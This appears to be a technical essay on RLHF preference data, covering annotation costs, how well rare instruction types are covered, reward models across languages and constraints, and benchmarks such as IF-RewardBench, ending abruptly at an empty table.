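Suppose a developer with $100,000 sets aside a tenth of it for medical questions. That buys 267 comparisons from physicians, and the rest buys 54,000 ordinary ones, so medicine makes up only 0.5% of the data. If 5% of users' questions are medical, they are ten times as common in use as in the comparisons, and the coverage coefficient is at least 10. For physicians to supply 10% of the comparisons, the developer would have to spend 71% of the budget on them. The dataset would then contain about 19,000 comparisons, down from the 60,000 the budget would buy if all were ordinary.

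The dollar gap between physicians and general annotators grows when each comparison needs several labels and the data must be collected again for new models. Having three physicians judge each of a thousand medical comparisons, and repeating this for each of five versions of a model, would cost $562,500. General annotators would cost $25,000 for the same work. At their rate, the annotators' time for all of Llama 2's comparisons would cost about $2.4 million.

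Judging each purchase by the average score also shifts spending away from medical questions, even if no one decides they are unimportant. If a type of instruction makes up 1% of a test set, raising the reward model's accuracy on it by ten percentage points raises the overall score by only 0.1 points. For the price of each physician's comparison, the developer could have bought 22 ordinary ones, which might well have raised the overall score more. A developer could counter this shift by setting a minimum for each type of instruction or by weighting errors by the harm they might do, but either choice means accepting a lower average for the same money.

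Meta's search for dangerous prompts shows how the remaining gaps take more work to find as a model improves. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to provoke unsafe answers, and Meta used their findings in later training. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, each person at first found an average of 1.8 successful prompts an hour, or one every 33 minutes. After several rounds of fixes, the rate fell to 0.45 an hour, or less than one every two hours.

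### Buying preference data in 2026

Developers publish little about what they pay for preference data. Lambert calls its collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy.

Lambert says that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and calls a contract of about $500,000 a smaller one. At the illustrative rates above, that sum would pay for 300,000 ordinary comparisons or about 13,000 from physicians, before any charge for the vendor's own work. A typical contract runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer often must discard much of the early data. If two of six equal deliveries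 were unusable, each usable comparison would cost 50% more.

Buyers also cannot easily pause collection, because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Buyers have to book weeks in advance for people who can judge mathematics or code. A team whose new model is late may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model. New and small customers also wait longer, because vendors favour large budgets and well-known names.

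OpenAI hired a small team for InstructGPT, but according to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Besides comparisons, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Paying for prompts can widen coverage directly, since the prompts determine which topics the training includes. A person or a model still has to judge the answers.

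Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Others collect choices from their own users, as OpenAI has done by showing two ChatGPT answers side by side. Such choices are cheap and come with real prompts. But people who ask a chatbot about a drug dose usually don't know the answer, so their choice is weak evidence of which dose is right. In Lambert's example of a ChatGPT comparison, the two answers were so similar that there was hardly anything to choose between them.

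### Asking people only about doubtful pairs

A developer can also let a model label most of the comparisons and pay people only for the ones it is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on two public datasets, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They report matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

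In their method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first labels every pair according to a written description of a good answer. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support GPT-4o's choice. GPT-4o was usually right when the support was strong, but more often wrong when the scores were close or favored the other answer, so people relabel pairs from the bottom of the ranking. A program reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly.

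The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The researchers repeat each human label several times so that the more numerous AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. Then the cycle repeats. The researchers ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset and used the last reward model to relabel each dataset in full.

On Anthropic's data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Per label, targeted human labeling gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs on Anthropic's data, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. In a separate test on Anthropic's data that began with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human input raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, whereas it reached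 87.7% with human input.

However, Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels for this experiment from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones, and they cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout the experiment. An AI judge rated models trained on the reversed labels higher, so many of the original labels were probably mistakes. But a reward model is also likely to disagree with correct labels on a rare type of instruction if they go against the pattern in the rest of the data. The cleaning could therefore have removed cases in which a specialist knows better than the majority.

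The reported savings are averages over each dataset, not broken down by type of instruction, and there are reasons to expect smaller savings on rare types. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake on every prompt of some type, the reward model can learn the mistake and support it strongly, and those pairs will not be sent to a person. People do check a sample of the strongly supported pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons, that is at most 161 pairs. A type that made up 0.4% of the comparisons, the share of InstructGPT's prompts with an explicit safety constraint, would on average contribute fewer than one pair to the sample. Relabelling existing pairs also cannot supply a kind of prompt that the dataset lacks.

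Reducing the number of human labels may not reduce spending by the same proportion, because people receive the difficult pairs. If each takes three times as long as an average pair, labeling 6% of the pairs will take 18% of the time people would need to label them all. That would still be a large saving, and it matters most where annotators are expensive. Xu and colleagues had such cases in mind, since sometimes only a company's own specialists are allowed to see its data.

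### Using human labels to guide AI judges

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 kinds of public source, kept 26 million, and trained a family of reward models on those. The best of these models averaged 85.8 out of 100 across seven reward-model tests, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times its size, averaged 73.8.

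The researchers built the first million or so comparisons in eight rounds. In each round, annotators checked some pairs carefully and a group of AI models labelled others. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair the reward model got wrong, a program fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched fewer when the reward model was right, and fewer still when the model was both right and confident. The AI models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

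No people took part after that. Reward models from the earlier rounds, including one trained only on human labels, checked the existing labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Pairs whose labels matched the models' predictions were kept, and many of the others were passed to the AI judges.

Preference pairs produced almost no improvement without human checking or examples. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the researchers' small starting dataset. In a test of the first round, having AI models filter the pairs without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be chance. Adding human-labelled examples raised it by another 0.9, and direct human checking raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. The AI judges dated from early 2025, and cost and access limits kept the researchers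 from using the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale, so present-day judges might do better without human help.

In a further test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. That gain means little, because the sets of pairs in the test already differed by up to 0.6. The gain was 1.1 when annotators also saw notes on the kind of task and on what a good answer needed. It reached 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and an AI model to run any code. Most of the benefit came from this slower work. A developer who cuts costs by hurrying annotators may be cutting the time that makes their labels worth buying, and five minutes may be too little even for many ordinary prompts.

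Liu and colleagues report scores by broad category, such as mathematics or safety, and not by how rare each type of prompt was in the data. Scores improved unevenly across categories, and judging whether an answer follows precise instructions remained the weakest. Fetching more pairs like the ones the reward model gets wrong should help with rare types of prompt if the human-labelled set contains examples of them. If it has no questions with false premises, for example, the reward model cannot get one wrong, so its errors won't lead the program to search for more.

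## Nemotron-Cascade and Rufus-Air: prompts the reward model rarely saw

A reward model can score any prompt and answer, including kinds that annotators never compared. A developer can therefore add neglected types of instruction to reinforcement learning without paying for new comparisons. The coverage bound gives no guarantee about scores for types missing from the preference data, but those scores might still be good enough to train on.

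Two industrial teams ran into the limits of this idea while building open models, and both narrowed the set of prompts they first used for RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model.

### Unstable training at Nvidia

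Nvidia trained its reward model on about 82,000 comparisons. Human annotators had judged roughly 46,000 of them, from the public collections HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The researchers created the other 36,000 without human judgments. For each one, they had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it drifted slightly off topic, then had a strong model answer the rewritten version. They labelled that answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the original prompt.

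When the researchers ran RLHF on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, training often became unstable or even collapsed. They blame inaccurate or misleading reward scores, and they restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's dataset. They report this from experience, without counting the failed runs or naming the prompts that did the most harm, so we can't tell from their report how large the risk is.

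The training algorithm may have magnified the bad scores. Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a familiar prompt score −3, −1, 1 and 3, while four answers to an unfamiliar prompt score −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 because the reward model can hardly distinguish them. The division gives both groups the same four values, so the second group's differences, which are mostly noise, change the policy as much as the first group's meaningful ones.

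Chang and colleagues met this problem in a stage that taught their model to search the web, with an AI judge grading the results. When only one of 16 attempts at a question succeeded, it got the same credit whether it beat the failures by 1 point or by 0.1. They compared two runs that differed only in whether they used the division. The run without it scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, and the run with it scored 49.7 to 58.7.

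### Why Nvidia removed the mathematics prompts

Nvidia also took mathematics and competitive programming out of RLHF. HelpSteer3 covers science, mathematics and code, so the reward model's training data probably included such prompts. The researchers were concerned that its scores would be less reliable than checking the final answer with a program, which they did in later stages.

In an early experiment, performance on AIME25, a set of 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, fell by 2%, or less than one problem, when the mathematics prompts were left in. Chang and colleagues do not consider changes of 2.6 to 2.8 points on the same kind of test meaningful. Nvidia's published AIME scores average 64 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance, but the drop was small even if it was real.

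An ordinary test of the reward model would not have predicted any harm. RewardBench is an English test that pairs better answers with worse ones, and the reward model picked the better answer on 98.4% of its reasoning questions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy keeps changing its answers in whatever way raises the reward model's score.

### What the narrower prompts taught

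RLHF improved one of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models at skills that the RLHF prompts left out. Its score rose from 72.8% to 75.0% on AIME25 and from 56.7% to 67.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to shorter, less repetitive answers, which let the model finish more of its reasoning within the length limit.

The same training lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check, such as word limits, from 70.8% to 50.1%. Its score on a second test of this kind rose slightly. The researchers attribute the drop to RLHF prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that encouraged qualities people like but that can conflict with strict constraints. The problem was therefore how the reward model scored answers, rather than a lack of similar prompts. A later training stage with verifiable rewards more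 than reversed the drop, and the finished model scored 90.2%.

### Larger reward models

Nvidia tested reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on the same policy. With the smallest model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much steadier, and accuracy on AIME25 was about 3% higher.

Runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model stayed stable for only about 350 steps. Changing how training averaged the loss extended this to 550 steps, and limiting the range of the reward scores extended it to 950. The second change raised the policy's score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts graded by an AI judge, from 48.7 to 50.8. But its style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so the longer run did not clearly improve the answers. The 72-billion-parameter reward model needed neither change.

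Wang and colleagues say that larger reward models are more resilient to unfamiliar answers from the policy. Their comparison does not show that a large reward model would make unfamiliar prompts safe to add. Much more preference data did not help either. A 72-billion-parameter reward model that started from a version trained on 15 million additional comparisons scored 94.1% on RewardBench, while one without them scored 95.2%.

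The reward model sometimes scored unfamiliar answers incorrectly in a way that helped training. It had never trained on unfinished reasoning, so it usually gave a low score when the policy ran out of space partway through, which discouraged rambling. The researchers added their own rule for answers to English prompts that slipped into another language, giving them the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

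### Amazon's search for prompts it could score

Amazon ran RLHF as the last of eight stages, to limit the time the policy had to exploit a learned reward. It collected no new human judgements and scored responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 family. AI models had labelled or filtered most of the comparisons used to train that family.

The team needed only prompts, which it took from public preference datasets. It first tried HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then dropped every example whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which removed about a third of the 112,052 prompts.

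HelpSteer3 offered a wider range of tasks, but the reward model had trouble scoring them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, though Chang and colleagues give no scores for these declines. Prompts that had complex constraints or required tools were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer met all the conditions.

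A check on stored answers would have suggested that the reward model handled HelpSteer3 better than HH-RLHF. On average, it scored preferred answers above rejected ones by 6.7 points for HelpSteer3 and 4.2 points for HH-RLHF. The difficulty appeared only when it scored the new model's own answers.

Nvidia had also used HelpSteer3 prompts, and its model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 3 points after RLHF. But Nvidia's reward model was nine times the size of Amazon's and had trained on HelpSteer3's comparisons. Either difference could explain why the prompts worked for Nvidia and not for Amazon, since a prompt can be out of distribution for one reward model but not for another.

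Amazon then trained on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that passed the filter. On a newer version of ArenaHard, the model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Its scores on the other tests the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, it still trailed GLM-4.5-Air, which was built from the same pretrained base and scored 60.3%.

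### The choice between wide and narrow prompts

Widening the range of prompts gives the policy preference training on types of instruction it would otherwise miss, but makes some of the reward model's scores unreliable. Both companies eased this problem by moving mathematics, programming and precise constraints into other stages, where a program or a judge model with a rubric graded the answers.

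That works when success has a definite test. It helps little with a question about a rare illness or a request for a tactful letter in a language that few annotators read. A program cannot grade these answers, and the reward model may have been trained on almost nothing like them. A developer who cannot afford new comparisons has to hope that the reward model scores unfamiliar prompts soundly, or that the policy applies to them what it learned on familiar ones.

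### Reward models and stated preferences

People who make unusual requests often say what kind of answer they need. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models account for this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then read all four and wrote a separate prompt to suit each one.

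In one task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, highly formal answer matches a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one matches a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best answer changes with the prompt, so a reward model that always favours the longest or most polished answer will do badly.

The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score on pairs was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. Amazon used the model with the best pair score for Rufus-Air, which is consistent with the team's trouble with complex instructions.

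The weakest area depended on the type of reward model. Dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO did worst on reasoning tasks, while general language models acting as judges did worst on writing. Zhou and Li had checked that the answers to mathematics and coding tasks were correct, so those answers differed mainly in style. A reward model that has mostly learned to prefer correct solutions would have little basis for choosing between them.

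The benchmark measures a narrow ability. Its results show that reward models often miss a clearly stated style preference, but they are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar subjects. AI models wrote the answers and the stated preferences. They also did much of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the tasks. The safety prompts are all harmless requests that sound dangerous.

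### Reward models in 23 languages

Researchers can measure more directly what happens far from most of the training data by translating a test and comparing scores across languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages, with about 2,870 comparisons in each. They removed items that had translated badly or depended on English concepts. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish then agreed with the original labels on 94% to 98% of a sample.

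All the reward models did worse in other languages than in English. General language models acting as judges lost 3% on average and 6% at most. Dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8% on average, and the worst of each type lost more than 13%. The table shows four of the ten best models. Its last column gives the change from English on ordinary chat prompts, in percentage points.

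| Model | Type | Highest score | Lowest score | Change in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | General model as judge | 85.2% (French) | 81.9% (Persian) | −1.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Dedicated reward model | 79.8% (Spanish) | 64.0% (Hebrew) | −20.8 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Dedicated reward model | 75.5% (Portuguese) | 60.5% (Greek) | −10.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Trained with DPO | 73.6% (German) | 57.5% (Persian) | −20.4 |

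Average accuracy across all the models was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%), and it tended to be higher in languages with more available text and data. Some models had much larger gaps between languages. The Llama-based reward model scored nearly 16 points lower in Hebrew than in Spanish, so its overall average would be a poor guide for a developer of a Hebrew assistant.

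The ten best models lost about 6 points on average in ordinary chat, harder chat and safety, but only about 2 points in reasoning. Reasoning questions usually have a right answer that stays the same in every language, while whether a reply is pleasant or a refusal is justified depends more on wording.

These losses may come from too little preference data, but the underlying models may also understand some languages less well. Part of the drop comes from the translations, since scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with a weaker translation system. The benchmark treats the preference recorded in English as correct in every language, so it cannot show where speakers of another language would reasonably choose differently.

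Newer reward models may do better. The English-trained one from *CroCo* averaged 88.2% accuracy across 23 languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo in Gureja and colleagues' tests. The average doesn't show whether accuracy in the weakest languages has caught up with the rest.

### Using a reward model in another language

A less accurate reward model can still be useful. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested summaries in six languages and open-ended conversation in three, using the reward models either to guide reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers.

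People who spoke the target language preferred the improved answers to those of the supervised model in 70% or more of cases for some combinations of languages and task. Across all 30 pairings of different languages, an AI judge preferred summaries picked by the reward model to those of the supervised model in 58.8% of comparisons on average. Reward models trained on machine-translated summaries and their human ratings did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

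A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to overvalue certain words in its own language, and that a policy writing in the same language can exploit this. They tested this by trying to predict the reward model's scores from the words in each summary alone. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they did not. This difference is consistent with their explanation but too small to confirm it.

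These gains are compatible with the losses in M-RewardBench because the two studies use different baselines. Gureja and colleagues compare a reward model's accuracy in other languages with its accuracy in English. Wu and colleagues compare the improved answers with those of a model that had no preference training. Suppose a reward model is right 76% of the time in English and 68% in Turkish. It is clearly worse in Turkish, but it still picks the better answer about two times in three, so selecting answers with it is better than not selecting. Harder optimisation gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

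The transfer also depended on good example answers in the target language for supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced these with machine translations, quality fell substantially, partly because the translated examples differed in subject and style. The task also stayed the same across languages, so a reward model that can judge a Turkish summary after learning from English ones may still fail on a type of request it has never seen in any language.

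Dang and colleagues (2024) relied less on transfer. According to Gureja and colleagues, Dang's team translated users' prompts into 23 languages, built preference data from the answers of two Cohere models, and used a Cohere reward model in training. This adds languages to the data without new human comparisons, but it doesn't fix any weakness the reward model has in a particular language.

### RLHF on new inputs

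The evidence on how well the policy itself generalises is more encouraging. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, using models built on Llama 7B. GPT-4 judged the answers.

In one experiment, models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles. RLHF produced better summaries than supervised fine-tuning on both, but the two methods' performance fell by about the same amount on news. In a second experiment, models trained on general instructions were tested on two new sets of instructions. On the easier set, performance again fell by about the same amount for both methods, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 points. On the harder set, where each prompt contained several steps that often built on one another, performance fell much less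 for RLHF than for supervised fine-tuning.

This need not conflict with Nvidia's unstable runs, because the unfamiliar prompts arrived at different times. Kirk and colleagues trained the RLHF models on familiar prompts and used the news articles and multi-step instructions only in the final test, when the reward model was no longer changing the policy. In Nvidia's failed runs, unfamiliar prompts were part of the training, so every bad score altered the policy. A developer can therefore follow Nvidia's rule and still hope for the benefit that Kirk and colleagues found. Nvidia, for example, saw gains in mathematics and programming without any such prompts in RLHF.

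Kirk and colleagues also tried a method in which the reward model did have to score answers to unfamiliar prompts. The supervised model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. On news articles, this method beat both RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. It depends on the reward model's accuracy, which fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, where annotators also agree with each other less.

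RLHF can worsen a model's behaviour on new prompts as easily as improve it. It made Nvidia's policy more concise on mathematics problems that the policy had not practised in RLHF, but worse at obeying explicit constraints. Good results on one unfamiliar type of prompt are therefore weak evidence about another.

### Supervised fine-tuning with better data

Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may depend on how narrow the supervised data are. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the apparent weakness of supervised fine-tuning to training sets that repeat fixed instructions. When the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. The paper did not test open-ended chat, where the reward usually comes from human preferences.

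A theoretical analysis, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), reaches a related conclusion. In its simplified model, a problem may have K kinds of answer, each corresponding to a solution method. Supervised fine-tuning is guaranteed to generalise to new problems if they require only methods that were each used in at least 1/log K of the training answers, or about 14% if K is 1,000. The guarantee would not cover a method used in only 1% of them.

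### The loss of variety

RLHF performed better on new inputs but produced less varied answers. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that the model had drifted towards one style. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

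In these experiments, strengthening the KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries and reduced their variety further, even though the penalty keeps the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be better for story writing and other tasks that need many different answers.

Less variety can also weaken the next round of preference data, because a better approach may never appear among the answers annotators compare. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both training methods made answers less varied, but reinforcement learning did so much more and left the model with more problems it could not solve at all.

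## IF-RewardBench: judging instructions with many constraints

Prompts with several constraints are common in business. A shop might want each reply to a customer to stay under 80 words, keep a formal tone, avoid promising a refund and end with a link to the returns page. InstructGPT had already handled such prompts poorly, and Amazon's team left them out of RLHF.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well 22 judge models assess answers to instructions of this kind. The best dedicated reward model ordered about 57% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

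### Why one score can miss a failed constraint

Each constraint adds a way for an answer to fail. If a model meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To meet all ten in 90% of its answers, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Real constraints interact. For example, a tight word limit makes it harder to fit in five required points. But a similar gap appears in practice. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on CFBench, a set of instructions with constraints. The model met 80% of the constraints but met every constraint in only 47% of the instructions.

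An answer can satisfy or break ten constraints in 1,024 different combinations, and a preference comparison doesn't record which ones it broke. The reward model may still be able to infer that an answer lost because it broke a common constraint, such as a 100-word limit, which many annotators will have enforced. But a request to avoid the letter "u" may never have come up, and an annotator who saw one could easily have missed a single "u" in a long answer.

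Style can also outweigh a missed condition. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a warm, well-organised answer and subtracts 1 for breaking a word limit. A polished answer that breaks the limit then scores 1 point more than a plain answer that keeps it, so training would teach the policy to favour polish over the limit. When RLHF lowered their model's score on checkable constraints, Nvidia's researchers blamed this kind of conflict.

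### How the researchers built the benchmark

Wen and colleagues began with about 24,600 instructions from 14 public benchmarks, users of an online chat service, and an AI model that added constraints to simple user prompts. They had language models score the instructions for quality and complexity and kept only those that scored highly on both. They then removed near-repeats, ambiguous requests and questions that needed highly specialised knowledge. After further balancing and checks, 842 instructions remained, with an average of 5.4 constraints each.

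The instructions are of three types. In 393 of them, a user sends a single message. Another 202 are multi-turn conversations, in which a constraint from an earlier message, such as a request for answers in French, may still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, which is text a developer places before the conversation to set rules for the model. If the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, the benchmark counts the system prompt as binding.

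Sixteen models wrote the answers, but all eight answers to any one instruction came from the same model. This kept differences in style and writing quality small, so that a judge would have to notice the constraints. The researchers dropped answers they could not rank against any other, which left 6,011 answers.

Programs checked the constraints for which a public benchmark supplied code. For the rest, two annotators independently marked whether each answer met each constraint. Another person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other answers. The 22 annotators were students and graduates who had passed a test, and their first judgements agreed 92% of the time. The dataset cost about $15,000, or roughly $18 per instruction.

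### Which answer is better

Wen and colleagues rank one answer above another only if the first is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a landlord wants a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday. The notice should have fewer than 60 words and exactly three sentences, sound friendly, and avoid the word "inconvenience". Four answers might meet or miss these constraints as follows.

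| Constraint | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 60 words | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Exactly three sentences | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| Friendly tone | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| Avoids "inconvenience" | Met | Missed | Met | Missed |

A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D, but B and C are not ranked against each other. B meets three constraints and C only two, but one of C's two is avoiding the forbidden word, which B uses. A landlord who had banned the word after complaints might prefer C. Ranking by the number of constraints met would put B first, but that assumes all constraints matter equally.

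Two annotators then reviewed each ranked pair. They rejected a pair if, for example, both answers broke a constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly, or if the lower-ranked answer was better written. The researchers kept only the 71.2% of pairs that both annotators accepted. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and on average about 11 of these remained for each instruction. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the close comparisons that a reward model has to score during training.

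### Kendall's tau

The researchers measured each judge's ranking with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two orderings. Ignoring ties,

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all ranked pairs).

The example has five ranked pairs. A judge that orders the answers A, B, D, C gets four pairs right and reverses C and D, so its tau is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. The order of B and C doesn't affect the score. A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, random guessing averages 0, and a completely reversed ranking has a tau of −1.

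The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) / 2, again ignoring ties. A tau of 0.133 therefore means about 57% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.513 means about 76% are.

### Ranking whole answers

In the first task, judges assessed whole answers without a checklist. General language models picked the better of two answers at a time, and the researchers combined the results from all pairs into a ranking. Dedicated reward models scored each answer, and those scores determined the ranking. The table gives tau for seven of the judges.

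| Judge | Type | Single message | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | General | 0.052 | 0.097 | −0.003 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Dedicated | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
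| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Dedicated | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Dedicated | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, from the family that supplied Amazon's reward model, was the best of the dedicated reward models.

A bias toward polished writing probably does not explain Skywork-Reward-V2's low score. RM-Bench, an earlier test, restyles weaker answers to look more polished. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that a reward model therefore does well on it only if it puts substance over style. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2 at 92.8 out of 100 on that test. In IF-RewardBench itself, the answers to each instruction share an author, and the better answer is longer in 49% of pairs. A reward model could be almost unaffected by style and still fail to detect that an answer has four bullet points when the user asked for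 three.

Wen and colleagues take the results as a sign that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. The table only partly supports this, because Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, did worse than the much smaller Skywork model. The judges that did much better were newer general models. They differ from the reward models in size, age and how they judge, and the benchmark cannot show how much each difference contributed.

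How a judge works affects how well it performs. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, a written procedure for judging answers. The model had to identify the relevant criteria, open a checklist or run a checking tool where one applied, and record its evidence on each criterion before deciding. Its average tau rose from 0.411 to 0.524, slightly above Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513, although Gemini-3-Flash remained better on system prompts. On three other benchmarks, the full procedure raised the judge's average score from 83.9 to 86.2, but just pasting these checklists and tools into its prompt lowered the score to 81.0.

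### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Skywork-Reward-V2 makes a consistent error on system prompts, although its tau of 0.039 is close to what random guessing would give. Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, an older benchmark in which the user often contradicts the system prompt. In one of these instructions, the system prompt asks for a single sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The single sentence is the better answer under the benchmark's rule.

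On these fifty instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2 had a tau of −0.489, so it ordered only about 26% of pairs correctly. It mostly scored answers that obeyed the user higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost as badly, at −0.474, and even Gemini-3-Flash reached only 0.161. In a similar conflict over the format of a blog post, Gemini-3-Flash identified the clash between the two sets of rules but still chose the answer that followed the user, giving its greater usefulness as the reason.

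Leaving out the fifty instructions would raise Skywork-Reward-V2's tau on system prompts to about 0.17, close to its score on single messages. Its overall average would still be low, at about 0.18. So the reward model has two separate problems. It often fails to detect broken constraints, and when two instructions clash, it usually favors the wrong one.

More comparisons of ordinary chats would not help with the second problem. A reward model can learn which instruction takes priority only from examples where instructions conflict, labelled by annotators who know the priority rule. Annotators who don't know it might reasonably prefer the answer that gives the user what they asked for.

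Multi-turn conversations are also difficult because the judge must work out which earlier constraints still apply. The stronger general models did worse on them than on single messages. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Llama-based reward model did somewhat better on them, though neither reached a tau of 0.21.

### Grading one constraint at a time

In a second task, judges received the checklist for each instruction and marked every constraint as met or missed. Each answer's score was the share of constraints it met, and the researchers ranked the answers by score. Human annotators who had not worked on the dataset also did this task. Besides tau, the table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. The F1 score for missed constraints is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and most of the violations it reports are real.

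| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, missed constraints | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
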